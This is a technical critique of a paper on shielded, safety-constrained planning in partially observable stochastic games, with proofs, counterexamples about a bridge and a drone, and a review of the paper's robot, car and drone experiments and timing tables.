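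### Why the permissive policy contains exactly the safe choices

Suppose the game starts in $W$ and the agent complies with $\omega$. On the agent's turn, every allowed action leads only to states in $W$. On the opponent's turn, every action also leads only to states in $W$, because the algorithm deletes any state from which an opponent's action could lead outside it. The game therefore never leaves $W$. Since $W$ contains no forbidden states, every compliant policy is safe, however it chooses among the allowed actions.

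We must also show that the algorithm has removed nothing safe. We number each deleted state by the pass that deleted it and give the forbidden states the number 0. In a deleted agent state, every action has a possible successor with a lower number. In a deleted opponent state, at least one action has such a successor, and the opponent can pick that action. So whatever the agent does, the number has a positive probability of falling at every move until it reaches 0 and the game enters $B$.

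Suppose a policy can reach a state $s$ in $W$ where it picks an action outside $\omega(s)$ with positive probability. This action can lead to a deleted state, from which the opponent can cause a violation with positive probability, so the policy is not almost-surely safe. Hence a policy is almost-surely safe exactly when the game starts in $W$ and the policy uses only allowed actions in every state it can reach.

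As the definition of almost-sure safety suggests, the algorithm and the proof use $\text{Post}$ but not the probabilities. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) mentions the corresponding fact for MDPs as a known result. If a cautious modeller gives every action a tiny chance of ending in a forbidden state, the safe region will therefore be empty.

To apply the result in the original game, the agent looks up its visible features and ignores the hidden ones:

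$$Act_\omega(x^r, x^s, y) = \omega(x^s, y).$$

This defines the restricted game. If the hidden features don't affect which visible states can come next, the remaining actions are also exactly the safe ones in the original game, by the argument in the previous section.

### Rules about more than one step

The algorithm needs a set of forbidden states, so a rule about a sequence of states has to be turned into a rule about single states that include some memory. One such sequence rule, used by Carr and colleagues, forbids having the pedestrian behind the car for two turns in a row.

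Let $T$ be the set of positions with the pedestrian behind the car, and let a new feature $m$ be 1 if the game was in $T$ on the agent's previous turn and 0 otherwise. The forbidden states are then

$$B = \{(s,m) : s \in T \text{ and } m = 1\}.$$

The feature must change only once per round. If it changed after every move, a single turn with the pedestrian behind the car could count twice, once before the pedestrian's move and once after it. The backward algorithm runs as before. When the pedestrian first gets behind the car, $\omega$ allows only actions after which the pedestrian cannot be there on the next turn.

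The extra feature at most doubles the number of states. A rule against $k$ such turns in a row needs a counter with $k$ values, so it multiplies the number of states by at most $k$. Another rule in the paper forbids the car from driving straight twice in a row near the pedestrian, so the state has to include the car's last action. The agent can keep these records itself because it sees everything they depend on. If $T$ depended on a hidden feature, $m$ would be hidden too, and the safety game could not include it.

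### Why goals are different

If two safe permissive policies are merged, so that the agent may do whatever either allows, the result still uses only actions in $\omega$ and is still safe, so there is a single largest set of safe choices. *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) proves that, without chance, every safety game has such a largest strategy. It also proves a converse, that a game with a largest winning strategy is in effect a safety game.

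Under a rule such as "eventually reach the goal", combining policies that each succeed can permit failure. Suppose a robot is next to its goal and can either wait or enter. It reaches the goal if it waits any finite number of times and then enters. A permissive policy that covers all these plans has to allow another wait after any number of waits, so it also allows the robot to wait for ever. Safety rules don't have this problem because a violation always happens after finitely many moves.

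A policy can reach a goal with probability one and still fail in some possible runs, whereas an almost-surely safe policy is safe in every possible run. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a player who must name the one card missing from a deck. The player draws a card, puts it back, shuffles, and repeats this until all 51 remaining cards have appeared. This succeeds with probability one, although it is possible that some card never turns up.

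One way to handle goals is to set a deadline. "Reach the goal within 10 steps" is a safety rule about a counter, and it has a largest permissive policy. A deadline of 20 steps gives a larger policy, and extending the deadline further keeps enlarging it. Bernet and colleagues use similar counters to turn a much wider class of games into safety games, though the new game can be exponentially larger than the original.

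Another way is to add conditions on what the agent does in the long run. The templates of Anand and colleagues forbid some moves, allow others only finitely often, and specify groups of moves from which the agent must keep choosing if it keeps returning to states where those moves are available. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extends this to games in which both players move at once. A list of forbidden actions is still enough for safety, but to meet a goal the agent may have to give certain actions a positive probability, because an opponent could block any predictable choice.

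For Carr and colleagues, this means the reward should encode a task such as delivering a parcel. The permissive policy only keeps the agent safe, so in the corridor it would let the robot stay at its charger forever.

### The mixed-integer program

Carr and colleagues compute the permissive policy with a mixed-integer linear program instead of the backward algorithm. Such a program minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Theirs follows one that Dräger, Forejt and colleagues designed in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) for quantitative requirements, such as a limit on the probability of a failure or on the expected number of moves.

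Quantitative requirements need a different approach because they often have no single largest set of allowed actions. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example in which the probability of a violation must be at most 0.3. The agent chooses between $a$ and $b$ in one state and between $c$ and $d$ in another. Only the combination of $a$ and $c$ breaks the limit, with a probability of 0.36. Forbidding either $a$ or $c$ keeps the agent within the limit, but neither of the resulting policies contains the other.

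The number of such conflicts can grow exponentially. Junges and colleagues consider a chain of choices that leads towards a forbidden state. At each stage, a risky action always moves the agent forward, while a cautious one does so half the time. With 20 stages and a limit of 1 in 2,048 on the probability of reaching the forbidden state, any ten risky actions break the limit, but nine do not. This gives 184,756 minimal combinations to rule out. The difficulty persists in recent work. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) notes that permissive templates do not extend directly from almost-sure guarantees to probability thresholds.

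If there is no largest set, we need some way to decide which of several sets is best. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) does this by charging a penalty for each blocked move, and Dräger and colleagues bring penalties to games with chance. In their version, $\psi(s,a)$ is the penalty for forbidding action $a$ in state $s$. The core of the program is

$$\text{minimise} \quad -x_{s_0} + \sum_{s \in S_1}\sum_{a} (1 - y_{s,a})\,\psi(s,a)$$

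subject to

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_{s_0} &\ge b, \\
\sum_a y_{s,a} &\ge 1 && \text{for } s \in S_1, \\
x_s &\le \sum_{t} P(t \mid s,a)\,x_t + r(s,a) + (1 - y_{s,a}) && \text{for } s \in S_1 \text{ and each } a, \\
x_s &\le \sum_{t} P(t \mid s,a)\,x_t + r(s,a) && \text{for } s \in S_2 \text{ and each } a.
\end{aligned}
$$

The variable $y_{s,a}$ is 1 if the policy allows action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The variable $x_s$ stands for the worst expected total of $r$ from state $s$, over all compliant policies and all opponents. Here $r$ is the quantity that the requirement limits, which need not be the agent's reward $R$. The constraints require a total of at least $b$ from the starting state $s_0$ and at least one allowed action in each agent state.

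The term $(1 - y_{s,a})$ switches off the constraint for a forbidden action, because the program first rescales $r$ so that adding 1 always satisfies the inequality. It also rescales the penalties to at least 1, so the term $-x_{s_0}$ only breaks ties between policies with equal penalties. Further variables handle loops in which $r$ is zero. Without them, the constraint for a state that leads only back to itself would be $x_s \le x_s$, which any value satisfies, so the program could assign the state a total that the agent never collects.

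In an example from the paper, a robot moves between four locations while a second robot may get in its way. The best permissive policy forbids only one action if the expected number of moves must be at most 5, and none if the limit is 16.

Dräger and colleagues prove that finding a policy whose penalty stays below a given bound is NP-hard. Their proof translates the knapsack problem, which involves packing items of high total value without exceeding a weight limit, into a permissive-policy problem. Penalties correspond to weights, and rewards to values. The problem is hard because one action has to be traded against another.

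Almost-sure safety involves no such trade-off. We can express it in the program by setting $r = -1$ for entering a forbidden state and $b = 0$. Each action is then either unsafe whatever else the policy allows, or compatible with all the other safe actions, so the backward algorithm can decide on each action separately and needs no penalties. Choosing the set of allowed actions at random doesn't help either, although Dräger and colleagues show that it can reduce the penalty in quantitative problems. When the permitted risk is zero, a policy can't allow an unsafe action even occasionally.

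As written, the penalty program can even give the wrong answer. It imposes the requirement only at the starting state but adds up penalties over all states, including those the agent can no longer reach. In the corridor with one charger, suppose the robot starts at the charger and each forbidden action has a penalty of 1. Keeping every safe action means forbidding five actions in the states the robot can reach. Forbidding only the action of leaving the charger gives a lower total penalty. The robot then never moves, and the program can allow every action in the other states without penalty because they are unreachable.

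Junges and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where policies that looked highly permissive often left the agent with few states to visit. Dräger and colleagues also offer dynamic penalties, which count a forbidden action only when the agent reaches the state where it is forbidden. But in a task that never ends, these penalties can add up to infinity. The corridor robot can keep returning to a state with a forbidden action, so every safe permissive policy has an infinite penalty and the program cannot rank them.

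Imposing the requirement at every state of the safe region would solve the problem, because the program would have to keep each of these states safe and could gain nothing by cutting them off. But this requires computing the safe region first, and once the backward algorithm has computed it, the permissive policy follows directly. The robot of Carr and colleagues does leave its charging station to visit rocks, so their computed policy avoids the extreme case. The choice of algorithm also makes little practical difference for their safety games, since the solver needed just over five seconds for the largest.

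## Does maximising reward within the safe actions give the best safe policy?

After the permissive policy $\omega$ removes the unsafe actions, the agent must still choose among the safe ones. Carr and colleagues use a solver for the reward POMDP to make this choice. They conclude that a policy that maximises reward in this POMDP is safe in the original game and earns the most reward of all safe policies there.

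The conclusion about safety is correct, but the one about reward is not correct in general, mainly because the safe actions depend on features that the reward POMDP leaves out. This objection, and a second one about what those features reveal, follow from the paper's definitions, not from a published critique.

An agent that follows a safety rule can earn less reward than one that ignores safety, as Carr and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on compositional shields. The question here is whether the method finds the best policy among those the rule allows.

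### The argument step by step

The argument of the 2021 paper has four steps.

1. Keep only the actions that $\omega$ allows, which gives the restricted game $G_\omega$.
2. Every policy for the agent in $G_\omega$ is safe (Corollary 1).
3. For every policy of the reward POMDP, the agent has a policy in the game with the same expected reward (Theorem 1).
4. A policy that maximises reward in the reward POMDP of $G_\omega$ is therefore safe and solves the joint problem.

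In the proof of Theorem 1, the agent plays the game by keeping the belief about $x$ that it would have in the POMDP and picking the action that the POMDP policy picks for that belief. The opponent's moves change only $y$, while the rewards and observations depend only on $x$, so no opponent can make the expected reward differ from the POMDP's.

The proof is sound if every action is always available and the probabilities for the next $x$ are the same for every $y$. But the theorem is not enough for the fourth step, which requires the highest expected reward in the reward POMDP, $V_{\text{POMDP}}$, to equal the highest that a safe policy can achieve in the game, $V_{\text{game}}$. Copying shows only that $V_{\text{game}} \ge V_{\text{POMDP}}$, and the paper doesn't prove the reverse inequality. After the restriction, even copying can fail, because the action to be copied may no longer be available.

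### Why the safety half holds

Every policy that complies with $\omega$ is safe (Corollary 1), whichever allowed actions it chooses. So if the solver makes a wrong assumption about the opponent, the agent may get less reward but will still be safe.

But the corollary applies only to policies of the restricted game, and to follow one, the agent has to look up $\omega(x^s,y)$ at every turn. A policy computed from a model without $y$ may pick an action that $\omega$ blocks in the current state, and taking that action could lead to a forbidden state. So the agent needs to check each action before taking it and have a rule for what to do when the check fails. The reward depends on this rule, which the paper doesn't specify.

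### The opponent can block profitable actions

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. It can cross a bridge for a reward of 10, take a detour for a reward of 4, or wait for a reward of 0. Crossing or taking the detour uses one move and ends the task. The opponent is either on the bridge or off it, and the agent must not cross while the opponent is there.

This game satisfies the separability assumptions. The reward depends only on the agent's position and action. The opponent changes only $y$, which records whether the opponent is on the bridge. Whether a state is forbidden depends only on visible features, because the forbidden states are those where the agent has just moved onto the bridge with the opponent on it. Nothing in the example is hidden, so partial observability does not cause the difficulty.

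The permissive policy allows all three actions when the bridge is free, and only the detour and waiting when it isn't. The reward POMDP leaves out $y$, so it has a single state for the fork. The paper's Definition 1 allows every agent action in every state of this POMDP, so the POMDP's best policy is to cross at once for a reward of 10. But if the opponent starts on the bridge and never leaves, no safe policy earns more than 4. An agent that follows the POMDP policy and waits whenever $\omega$ blocks the bridge earns 0.

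Other opponents give other values. Suppose that before each of the agent's turns, the opponent is on the bridge with probability one half, regardless of where it was before. Let the discount factor be 0.9 and let $V$ be the value of waiting for the bridge to clear, starting with the opponent on it. Then

$$V = 0.9\left(\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 V\right), \qquad \text{so } V \approx 8.18.$$

Waiting is now better than the detour. If the opponent is on the bridge with probability $q$ instead of one half, the value of waiting is $9(1-q)/(1-0.9q)$, which is more than 4 when $q$ is below about 0.93.

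The best safe policy therefore depends on what the opponent does, so "most reward" is ambiguous again. Reward separability was meant to remove this ambiguity. It prevents the opponent from changing an action's reward, but not from changing whether the action is safe.

The same thing happens to the robot in the corridor with a charger at each end. Suppose the corridor is four steps long, the battery holds five units, and a valuable rock lies one step from the charger where the robot starts. Sampling and waiting each use one unit of charge. If the opponent always keeps that charger active, the robot can take two samples on every trip. If the opponent switches to the other charger after each recharge, without affecting the rock or the sensor, the robot must keep walking straight from one end to the other and never has enough charge to take a sample.

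In the paper's version of this task, the 56-state reward POMDP leaves out the charge level and the active charging station, although both affect which actions are safe. Carr and colleagues write that the permissive policy rules out the move from one room to the next when the first station is active, and that the POMDP solver takes this into account. The 56-state model can't represent that rule exactly, because it uses the same state for a full battery and a nearly empty one. The paper doesn't explain how the implementation handles this.

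Work on similar models usually ensures that the agent knows its available actions. *The Partially Observable Games We Play for Cyber Deception* (2018) assumes that the player with partial sight can observe which actions it has. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), a survey by Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues including Carr and Topcu, requires that any two states with the same observation have the same available actions. The survey does not discuss the 2021 method. The reward POMDP cannot meet the survey's requirement, because a single state in it stands for several states of the restricted game that have different available actions.

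Delft University of Technology's record of the paper by Carr and colleagues lists no correction, and the abstract there still calls the POMDP policy "safe and reward-maximal" for the game.

### The opponent's features can carry information

Dropping $y$ can also make the POMDP's value too low, because the agent sees $y$ in the game and $y$ may contain information about the hidden features.

For example, a drone is either at its destination or in a similar-looking street, each with probability one half. A wall stands just east of the destination, while the other street is open. Landing has a reward of 10 at the destination and $-10$ anywhere else. Giving up has a reward of 0, and trying to fly east has a reward of $-1$. The drone has no sensor that distinguishes the two places, but it sees its position relative to a balloon. For simplicity, the balloon is moored, and moving one cell east would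 not break the safety rule.

In the reward POMDP, trying to fly east doesn't help, because the drone receives no observation that distinguishes the two places. The probability that it is at the destination stays at one half, so the expected reward of landing stays at 0. The best policy is to give up or land at once, and $V_{\text{POMDP}} = 0$.

In the game, the drone can try to fly east and then check its position relative to the balloon. If this hasn't changed, the wall must have stopped it, so it is at the destination and should land. If it has changed, the drone should give up. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected reward is

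$$-1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac12 \times 10 = 3.5.$$

The example is consistent with Theorem 1, because the drone could copy the POMDP policy and earn 0. But the theorem doesn't rule out a game policy that earns more.

The example also works without a hard wall. Suppose strong wind keeps the drone in place 90% of the time in the street with the destination and 10% of the time in the other street, and that landing anywhere in the right street counts. Both outcomes are possible in both streets, so the hidden position doesn't affect which relative positions can come next. This is the condition under which the safety game removes only unsafe actions. Even so, if the drone stays in place, the probability that it is in the right street rises to 0.9, and landing has an expected reward of 8. Trying to move once and landing only if the drone hasn't moved earns $-1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac12 \times 8 = 2.6$, which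 is still more than 0.

The paper's equation (3) would exclude these examples, since under it the agent's moves don't affect $y$. But the drone in the paper doesn't satisfy that equation either. Even in games that do, how much the agent can learn from $y$ also depends on the opponent, who sees the hidden features. A balloon that always drifted towards the destination would show the drone where to go. A balloon that knew the drone's position could also hide information by moving so that both cases looked the same.

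### When the conclusion is exact

The reward POMDP gives the right answer if two conditions hold. One is that the allowed actions do not depend on $y$:

$$\omega(x^s,y_1) = \omega(x^s,y_2) \quad \text{whenever both states are in the safe region.}$$

The POMDP must then include any feature in $x^s$ that affects the allowed actions, and show it to the agent. The other condition is that the agent's moves do not make $y$ informative about the hidden features. This is the case if the transition probabilities split into two factors,

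$$P_1(x',y' \mid x,y,a) = P_r(x' \mid x,a)\; Q(y' \mid x^s, x^{s\prime}, y, a),$$

so that the next $y$ depends only on things the agent sees. The starting value of $y$ must be independent of the hidden features as well.

Under these conditions, $V_{\text{POMDP}}$ is the highest expected reward that a safe policy can guarantee against every opponent. Copying the best POMDP policy guarantees this much, because all its actions are allowed and its reward doesn't depend on $y$. No policy can guarantee more, because none can earn more than $V_{\text{POMDP}}$ against an opponent that ignores the hidden features when it chooses its moves. With this opponent, an agent in the POMDP could simulate the whole history of $y$ by drawing random numbers, and then follow any game policy as if the simulated $y$ were real. Its rewards would have the same distribution as in the game, so the game policy can't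 earn more than the best POMDP policy, which earns $V_{\text{POMDP}}$.

The result concerns a guarantee. Against a particular opponent whose moves give away something hidden, the agent may be able to earn more.

The condition on the allowed actions is restrictive. None of the three test tasks meets it, because the safe moves depend on where the balloon is, which charging station is active or where the pedestrian is. It holds in some games where the opponent can react quickly. If crossing the bridge took two turns and the opponent could always step onto it between those turns, crossing would be unsafe wherever the opponent stood. The permissive policy would therefore never allow it, and the reward POMDP would give the correct value of 4.

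When the allowed actions do depend on $y$, two POMDPs can give bounds on the value a safe policy can guarantee. In the first, the agent may use only the actions that are safe for every $y$, and its best value is a lower bound. In the second, the agent may use any action that is safe for at least one $y$. If the condition on information holds, the best value in this POMDP is an upper bound, by the same simulation argument. For the bridge, the bounds are 4 and 10. In tasks where the bounds are close, dropping $y$ does little harm.

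### Allowing only the actions that are always safe

The lower bound comes with a policy, so it also offers a simple repair. The planner replaces $\omega$ with

$$\omega_{\text{all}}(x^s) = \bigcap_{y} \omega(x^s,y),$$

where $y$ ranges over the values for which $(x^s,y)$ is in the safe region. Every action that remains is available whatever the opponent does, so the copying argument works. The policy is safe and has the same expected reward against every opponent. With one bridge and an opponent that never leaves it, this even gives the best possible result, which is 4.

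Now suppose there are two bridges with a reward of 10 each, and the opponent always stands on one of them. Neither bridge is safe for every $y$, so $\omega_{\text{all}}$ removes both and leaves a reward of 4. But an agent that looks at $y$ can take the free bridge and earn 10 every time. If the fork had no detour and the agent couldn't wait, $\omega_{\text{all}}$ would be empty, even though a safe policy existed.

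### Keeping the opponent's features and modelling its behaviour

The planner can also keep $y$ in its model and assume probabilities for the opponent's moves. The restricted game is then a POMDP whose state includes $y$, and the planner can work out how likely each action is to be available later. Safety does not depend on the assumed probabilities, because $\omega$ still accounts for every possible move.

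*Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) studies how much action availability matters in MDPs. In its example, an agent in one state can stay there or go to a second state, with a reward of 0.5 either way. In the second state, an action with a reward of 1 is available with probability $p$, and the only alternative has a reward of 0. Both actions lead back to the first state. A planner that assumes every action is always available keeps going to the second state. If $p = 0.2$, the agent then earns 0.35 per step on average, while staying in the first state would earn 0.5.

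They also show when the planner can leave the set of available actions out of the state. This works if the set is random and depends only on the current state, not on the past. The value of a state is then

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_A\left[\max_{a \in A}\Big(R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big)\right],$$

where $A$ is the random set of available actions. A best policy ranks the actions in each state and takes the highest-ranked one available. For the bridge with an opponent that is there half the time, the ranking is to cross, then wait, then take the detour. If the opponent is there 95% of the time, the detour moves ahead of waiting.

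An opponent in a safety game seldom fits this description, because its next position depends on its current one. Suppose the opponent is still on the bridge half the time in the long run, but has only a 5% chance of moving on or off each turn. Waiting for it to leave is then worth about 3.10, not 8.18, so the agent should take the detour. To choose correctly, the agent needs a model that includes $y$ and its transition probabilities, not just the long-run frequency.

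Keeping $y$ makes the planning model larger, but the belief doesn't grow because the agent sees $y$. In the sampling task, the belief still covers only the eight possible combinations of rock qualities, and the full model, with 672 states, is small for a POMDP solver.

This repair can fail if the opponent does not behave as assumed. For example, an agent that expects the opponent to leave the bridge half the time will wait for ever, and earn 0, if the opponent never leaves.

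*Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) studies strategies for fully observable games that guarantee a minimum result against any opponent and also do well on average against a given model of the opponent. Its results concern average payoffs and shortest paths, but the idea also applies to the bridge. If the agent waits for at most two turns and then takes the detour, it always earns at least $0.9^2 \times 4 = 3.24$, and it earns about 7.34 on average against the opponent that is there half the time. It gives up a small part of both the best guaranteed value and the best average value in exchange for protection against a wrong model.

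A planner can also allow for several models at once. *Playing Against a Partially-Known Opponent* (2026) evaluates a strategy by its worst result over a given set of possible opponents, and proves that computing the best worst-case value takes at most polynomial memory in the class of games it studies. Suppose the agent knows that the opponent is on the bridge either 50% or 80% of the time, independently at each turn. Waiting has an expected reward of at least 6.43 in both cases, so the agent can rule out the detour without knowing which percentage is right.

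### Solving for the worst-case reward

If nothing is known about the opponent, the planner can look for the policy with the highest guaranteed reward in the restricted game:

$$\max_{\sigma_1}\;\min_{\sigma_2}\;\mathbb{E}^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_t\right].$$

This gives 4 with one bridge and 10 with two. It also gives the original problem a definite meaning without assuming a model.

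In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) had already done this for games without chance in which the agent sees everything. They compute the largest permissive strategy, remove all other moves, and use reinforcement learning to find the strategy with the best worst-case reward. For safety rules about the current and next step, they prove that the result is the best safe strategy. The proof works because their restricted game keeps the opponent's position. The trouble with the 2021 method comes from the step that drops the opponent's position.

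In one test, two robots take turns on a four-by-four grid. The controlled robot must avoid a collision and earns a reward of 1 whenever it ends its move diagonally next to the other robot. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that needs $k$ steps to reach such a position can earn a total discounted reward of at most $0.9^k/(1-0.9)$. The learned values for zero to three steps were 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, which match this limit exactly.

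Wen and colleagues also measured the effect of leaving some good choices out of the permissive strategy. They required the robot to keep returning to one of two cells, a rule for which no largest permissive strategy exists. On a three-by-three grid, a permissive strategy without memory allowed a maximum reward of 5.74. Strategies that set a deadline for the next visit allowed 8.09 with the shortest deadline and 9.86 with the longest, though the learning time rose from about 10 seconds to 276. Optimality therefore also requires that $\omega$ contain every safe action. The backward algorithm ensures this, but the program that penalises forbidden actions may not.

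Removing the unsafe actions makes the game smaller, but with hidden features, maximising reward in it is still the hard general problem that Carr and colleagues designed their method to avoid. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) defines the value of a one-sided game in the same way, and Badings and colleagues call realistic cases largely intractable.

Planning for the worst case can also be too pessimistic. Against the opponent that is on the bridge half the time, the worst-case policy takes the detour and earns 4, although waiting would earn 8.18.

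### Planning again at every step

An agent can also plan afresh at each turn, using only the actions that are safe at that moment. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) does this for POMDPs without an opponent. It adds shields to POMCP, an algorithm that simulates many possible futures from the current belief before each action. In tests on large POMDPs, the shields kept the agent safe where POMCP alone did not, with a negligible effect on planning time.

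In the game, replanning lets the agent choose another action when its preferred one is blocked, but it doesn't fix a model that leaves out $y$. At the fork, the planner takes into account that the bridge is blocked now. Its model has no opponent, though, so it treats the bridge as free on the next turn and values waiting at $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The detour is worth only 4, so the agent waits. The calculation is the same on every turn that the bridge is blocked, so if the opponent never leaves, the agent waits for ever. The simulated futures have to include the opponent's moves, which again requires a model of the opponent or a worst-case assumption.

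The table gives the expected rewards for the bridge examples with a discount factor of 0.9. In the games with one bridge, the opponent starts on it.

| Method | Opponent never leaves | There half the time, independently each turn | There half the time, moves with probability 5% | Two bridges, one always blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replan each turn without $y$ | 0 | 8.18 | 3.10 | 10 |
| Only actions safe for every $y$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
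| Keep $y$, with a correct model | 4 | 8.18 | 4 | 10 |
| Worst-case reward | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Wait at most two turns, then detour | 3.24 | 7.34 | 3.76 | 10 |

Keeping $y$ with a correct model gives the best result in every column, but a correct model may not be available. For the sampling robot, it would be reasonable to keep the charge level and the active station in the planning model and estimate how often the second machine switches stations. With a bad estimate, the robot would collect fewer samples, but the permissive policy would still keep it from running out of charge.

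## What did the simulations and the robot experiment show?

Carr and colleagues computed policies for the sampling robot, the car and the delivery drone. They ran the robot's policy on a real machine and the car's policy in a driving simulator. Finding the safe actions took seconds, while planning for reward took nearly all of the computing time. There is much less evidence about how well the policies perform.

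### The robot and its charger

The robot's task is a version of RockSample, a standard test problem that Smith and Simmons designed for *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2012). In the original, a rover on a grid gets a reward of 10 for sampling a good rock. It can check rocks from afar with a sensor whose accuracy falls exponentially with distance.

Carr and colleagues replace the grid with seven rooms. Two contain charging stations, three contain rocks, and the other two only connect them. The robot can move to an adjacent room, stay put, check a rock, sample it or shut down. The sensor works only in the same room as the rock, so the robot has to spend charge to learn anything. As before, the sensor is right 80% of the time, a sample adds or subtracts 25, and every action subtracts 1.

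The opponent represents the Perseverance rover, whose other tasks take priority over charging its helper robot. Every five steps, the opponent may change which station is active. The robot's battery holds five units.

This leaves little room for collecting samples. One rock is two moves from the first station, so a round trip takes four units and leaves one for either checking the rock or sampling it. Another rock is three moves away, so the permissive policy rules out a round trip from that station, which would take six units.

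In the physical experiment, a TurtleBot 3 Waffle Pi, a small wheeled robot, followed a policy computed in advance. Pink objects stood for good rocks and white ones for bad rocks, but the robot did not have to tell the colours apart because a program generated the sensor readings at random with the stated accuracy. The experiment therefore tested whether a real robot could carry out the policy, but did not test its ability to perceive its surroundings.

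The paper shows video stills from steps 1 to 3 and 26 to 28. It does not report how many runs there were, how much reward the robot collected or whether it ever ran out of charge. The caption to the map of the rooms mistakenly lists target T1 as both good and bad. The main text gives T1 and T3 as the good targets, so the bad one must be T2.

### The car and the pedestrian

The car drives across a grid of intersections to a goal. It sees only the traffic lights directly in front of it and keeps a belief about the others, which change colour at random. At a yellow light it may go straight but not turn. The pedestrian ignores the lights and moves one intersection for every two actions of the car.

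Carr and colleagues test two safety rules separately. The first is that the pedestrian, who is trying to read the number plate, must not be behind the car for two turns in a row. The second is that the car must not drive straight twice in a row within one space of the pedestrian, which they call "speeding".

The two rules need different features. The first rule needs the car's direction of travel, to determine what is behind it, and the pedestrian's relative position, measured by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The speeding rule needs the car's speed, measured by radar, but not its direction. The safety game has 1,048 states for the first rule and 226 for the speeding rule.

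The team ran the car's policies in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In their illustration, the car takes a different route because the speeding rule stops it from driving fast past the pedestrian. They note that the permissive policy often just prevents the car from going straight, so it takes routes where it knows less about the lights. Again, they don't give the number of runs or violations.

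The proof rules out violations if the model is right, so counting them would mainly test the model. For example, a robot that sometimes needed two units of charge to cross a room could run out of power while following the permissive policy exactly. Repeated runs could have revealed such errors in the model.

The paper's abstract mentions high-fidelity simulations of both the drone and the car, but the body describes a simulator only for the car. The numbers for the drone come from a grid model.

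### How long the computations took

The researchers used Storm, a tool for analysing probabilistic models, to solve the reward POMDPs. They used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to solve the mixed-integer program for the permissive policies. The computer had eight 1.9 GHz cores and a memory limit of 12 GB. Any computation that took more than 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours) counted as a failure.

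| Task | Reward POMDP: states | Reward POMDP: seconds | Result | Safety game: states | Safety game: seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drone, map 5, window 3 | 1,729 | 150.93 | 12.35 | 8 | 0.08 |
| Drone, map 5, window 4 | 1,729 | 150.93 | 12.35 | 15 | 0.13 |
| Drone, map 15, window 5 | 37,065 | 823.12 | 42.04 | 24 | 0.23 |
| Drone, map 25, window 7 | 165,529 | 3,077.10 | 62.90 | 48 | 0.81 |
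| Drone, map 40, window 7 | 663,229 | 25,301.00 | 103.83 | 48 | 0.81 |
| Sampling robot | 56 | 1.32 | 14.96 | 84 | 0.12 |
| Car, grid 3, not followed | 26,244 | 350.23 | 6.42 | 1,048 | 5.31 |
| Car, grid 3, no speeding | 26,244 | 350.23 | 6.42 | 226 | 1.25 |
| Car, grid 4, no speeding | 262,144 | 5,032.91 | 10.38 | 226 | 1.25 |

The drone's result is the expected number of steps to visit both destinations, so lower is better. The robot's is the expected reward. The paper does not say what the car's result measures, but it is probably a number of steps, like the drone's.

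For a window $n$ cells wide, the drone's safety game has $n^2-1$ states, one for each cell except the balloon's. The maps of size 25 and 40 therefore share the same game, as do the two sizes of street grid under the speeding rule.

Errors in the printed formulas make the drone's numbers hard to reproduce. The "and" in the safety rule should be an "or", and the definition of the window allows a distance of up to $n$ cells in each direction, which for $n=3$ gives 48 permitted positions instead of 8.

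The drone's reward POMDP is also larger than its definition implies. A map five cells wide has 25 positions, or 50 if the state records whether the drone has visited the headquarters, but the model has 1,729 states. From map size 15 to 40, the number of states grows about eighteenfold, while the number of positions grows about sevenfold. The paper does not explain what the extra states represent.

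Solving the reward POMDP takes at least 90% of the computing time in every case, and over 98% for the drone and the car. The largest case took about seven hours. The approach makes the safety calculation quick, but planning under partial observability is still slow.

### The comparison with a joint model

Carr and colleagues also solved some of the tasks without the separation, to show what it saves. They assumed that the opponent picks each action with equal probability, which turns the game into a single POMDP whose state includes the opponent's features. They did not restrict the agent to safe actions in this model.

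| Task | Joint model: states | Joint model: seconds | Separated method: seconds | Joint model: result | Separated method: result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drone, map 5, window 3 | 5,450 | 403 | 151 | 26.11 | 12.35 |
| Drone, map 15, window 5 | 503,930 | 6,943 | 823 | 67.12 | 42.04 |
| Drone, map 25, window 7 | timed out | timed out | 3,078 | none | 62.90 |
| Car, grid 3, not followed | 944,784 | timed out | 356 | none | 6.42 |

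Leaving out the opponent's features made the separated method 2.7 times as fast as the joint model on the small drone map and 8.4 times as fast on the medium one. The separated method also finished two tasks on which the joint model ran out of time.

But the joint model optimises against one particular opponent and doesn't guarantee safety against that opponent or any other. It solves a different problem, so the comparison can't show that the separated method is faster than another way of finding safe policies.

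Carr and colleagues say their models are too large to compare feasibly with existing solvers for partially observable games. That is a fair reason for leaving out the larger cases, but it is less convincing for the smallest drone map or the sampling robot, whose full state has only 672 combinations of features. A newer solver, such as Hammar and Alpcan's, could now be tried on these smaller cases, though it would need a separate way to enforce safety.

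Keeping the opponent's features in the planning model is one way to repair the loss of optimality. Judging by the joint model's times, this repair would be practical on small drone maps but might not be on larger ones, unless removing the unsafe actions made the model much easier to solve. The researchers did not test a joint model restricted to safe actions, which would have been the most informative baseline.

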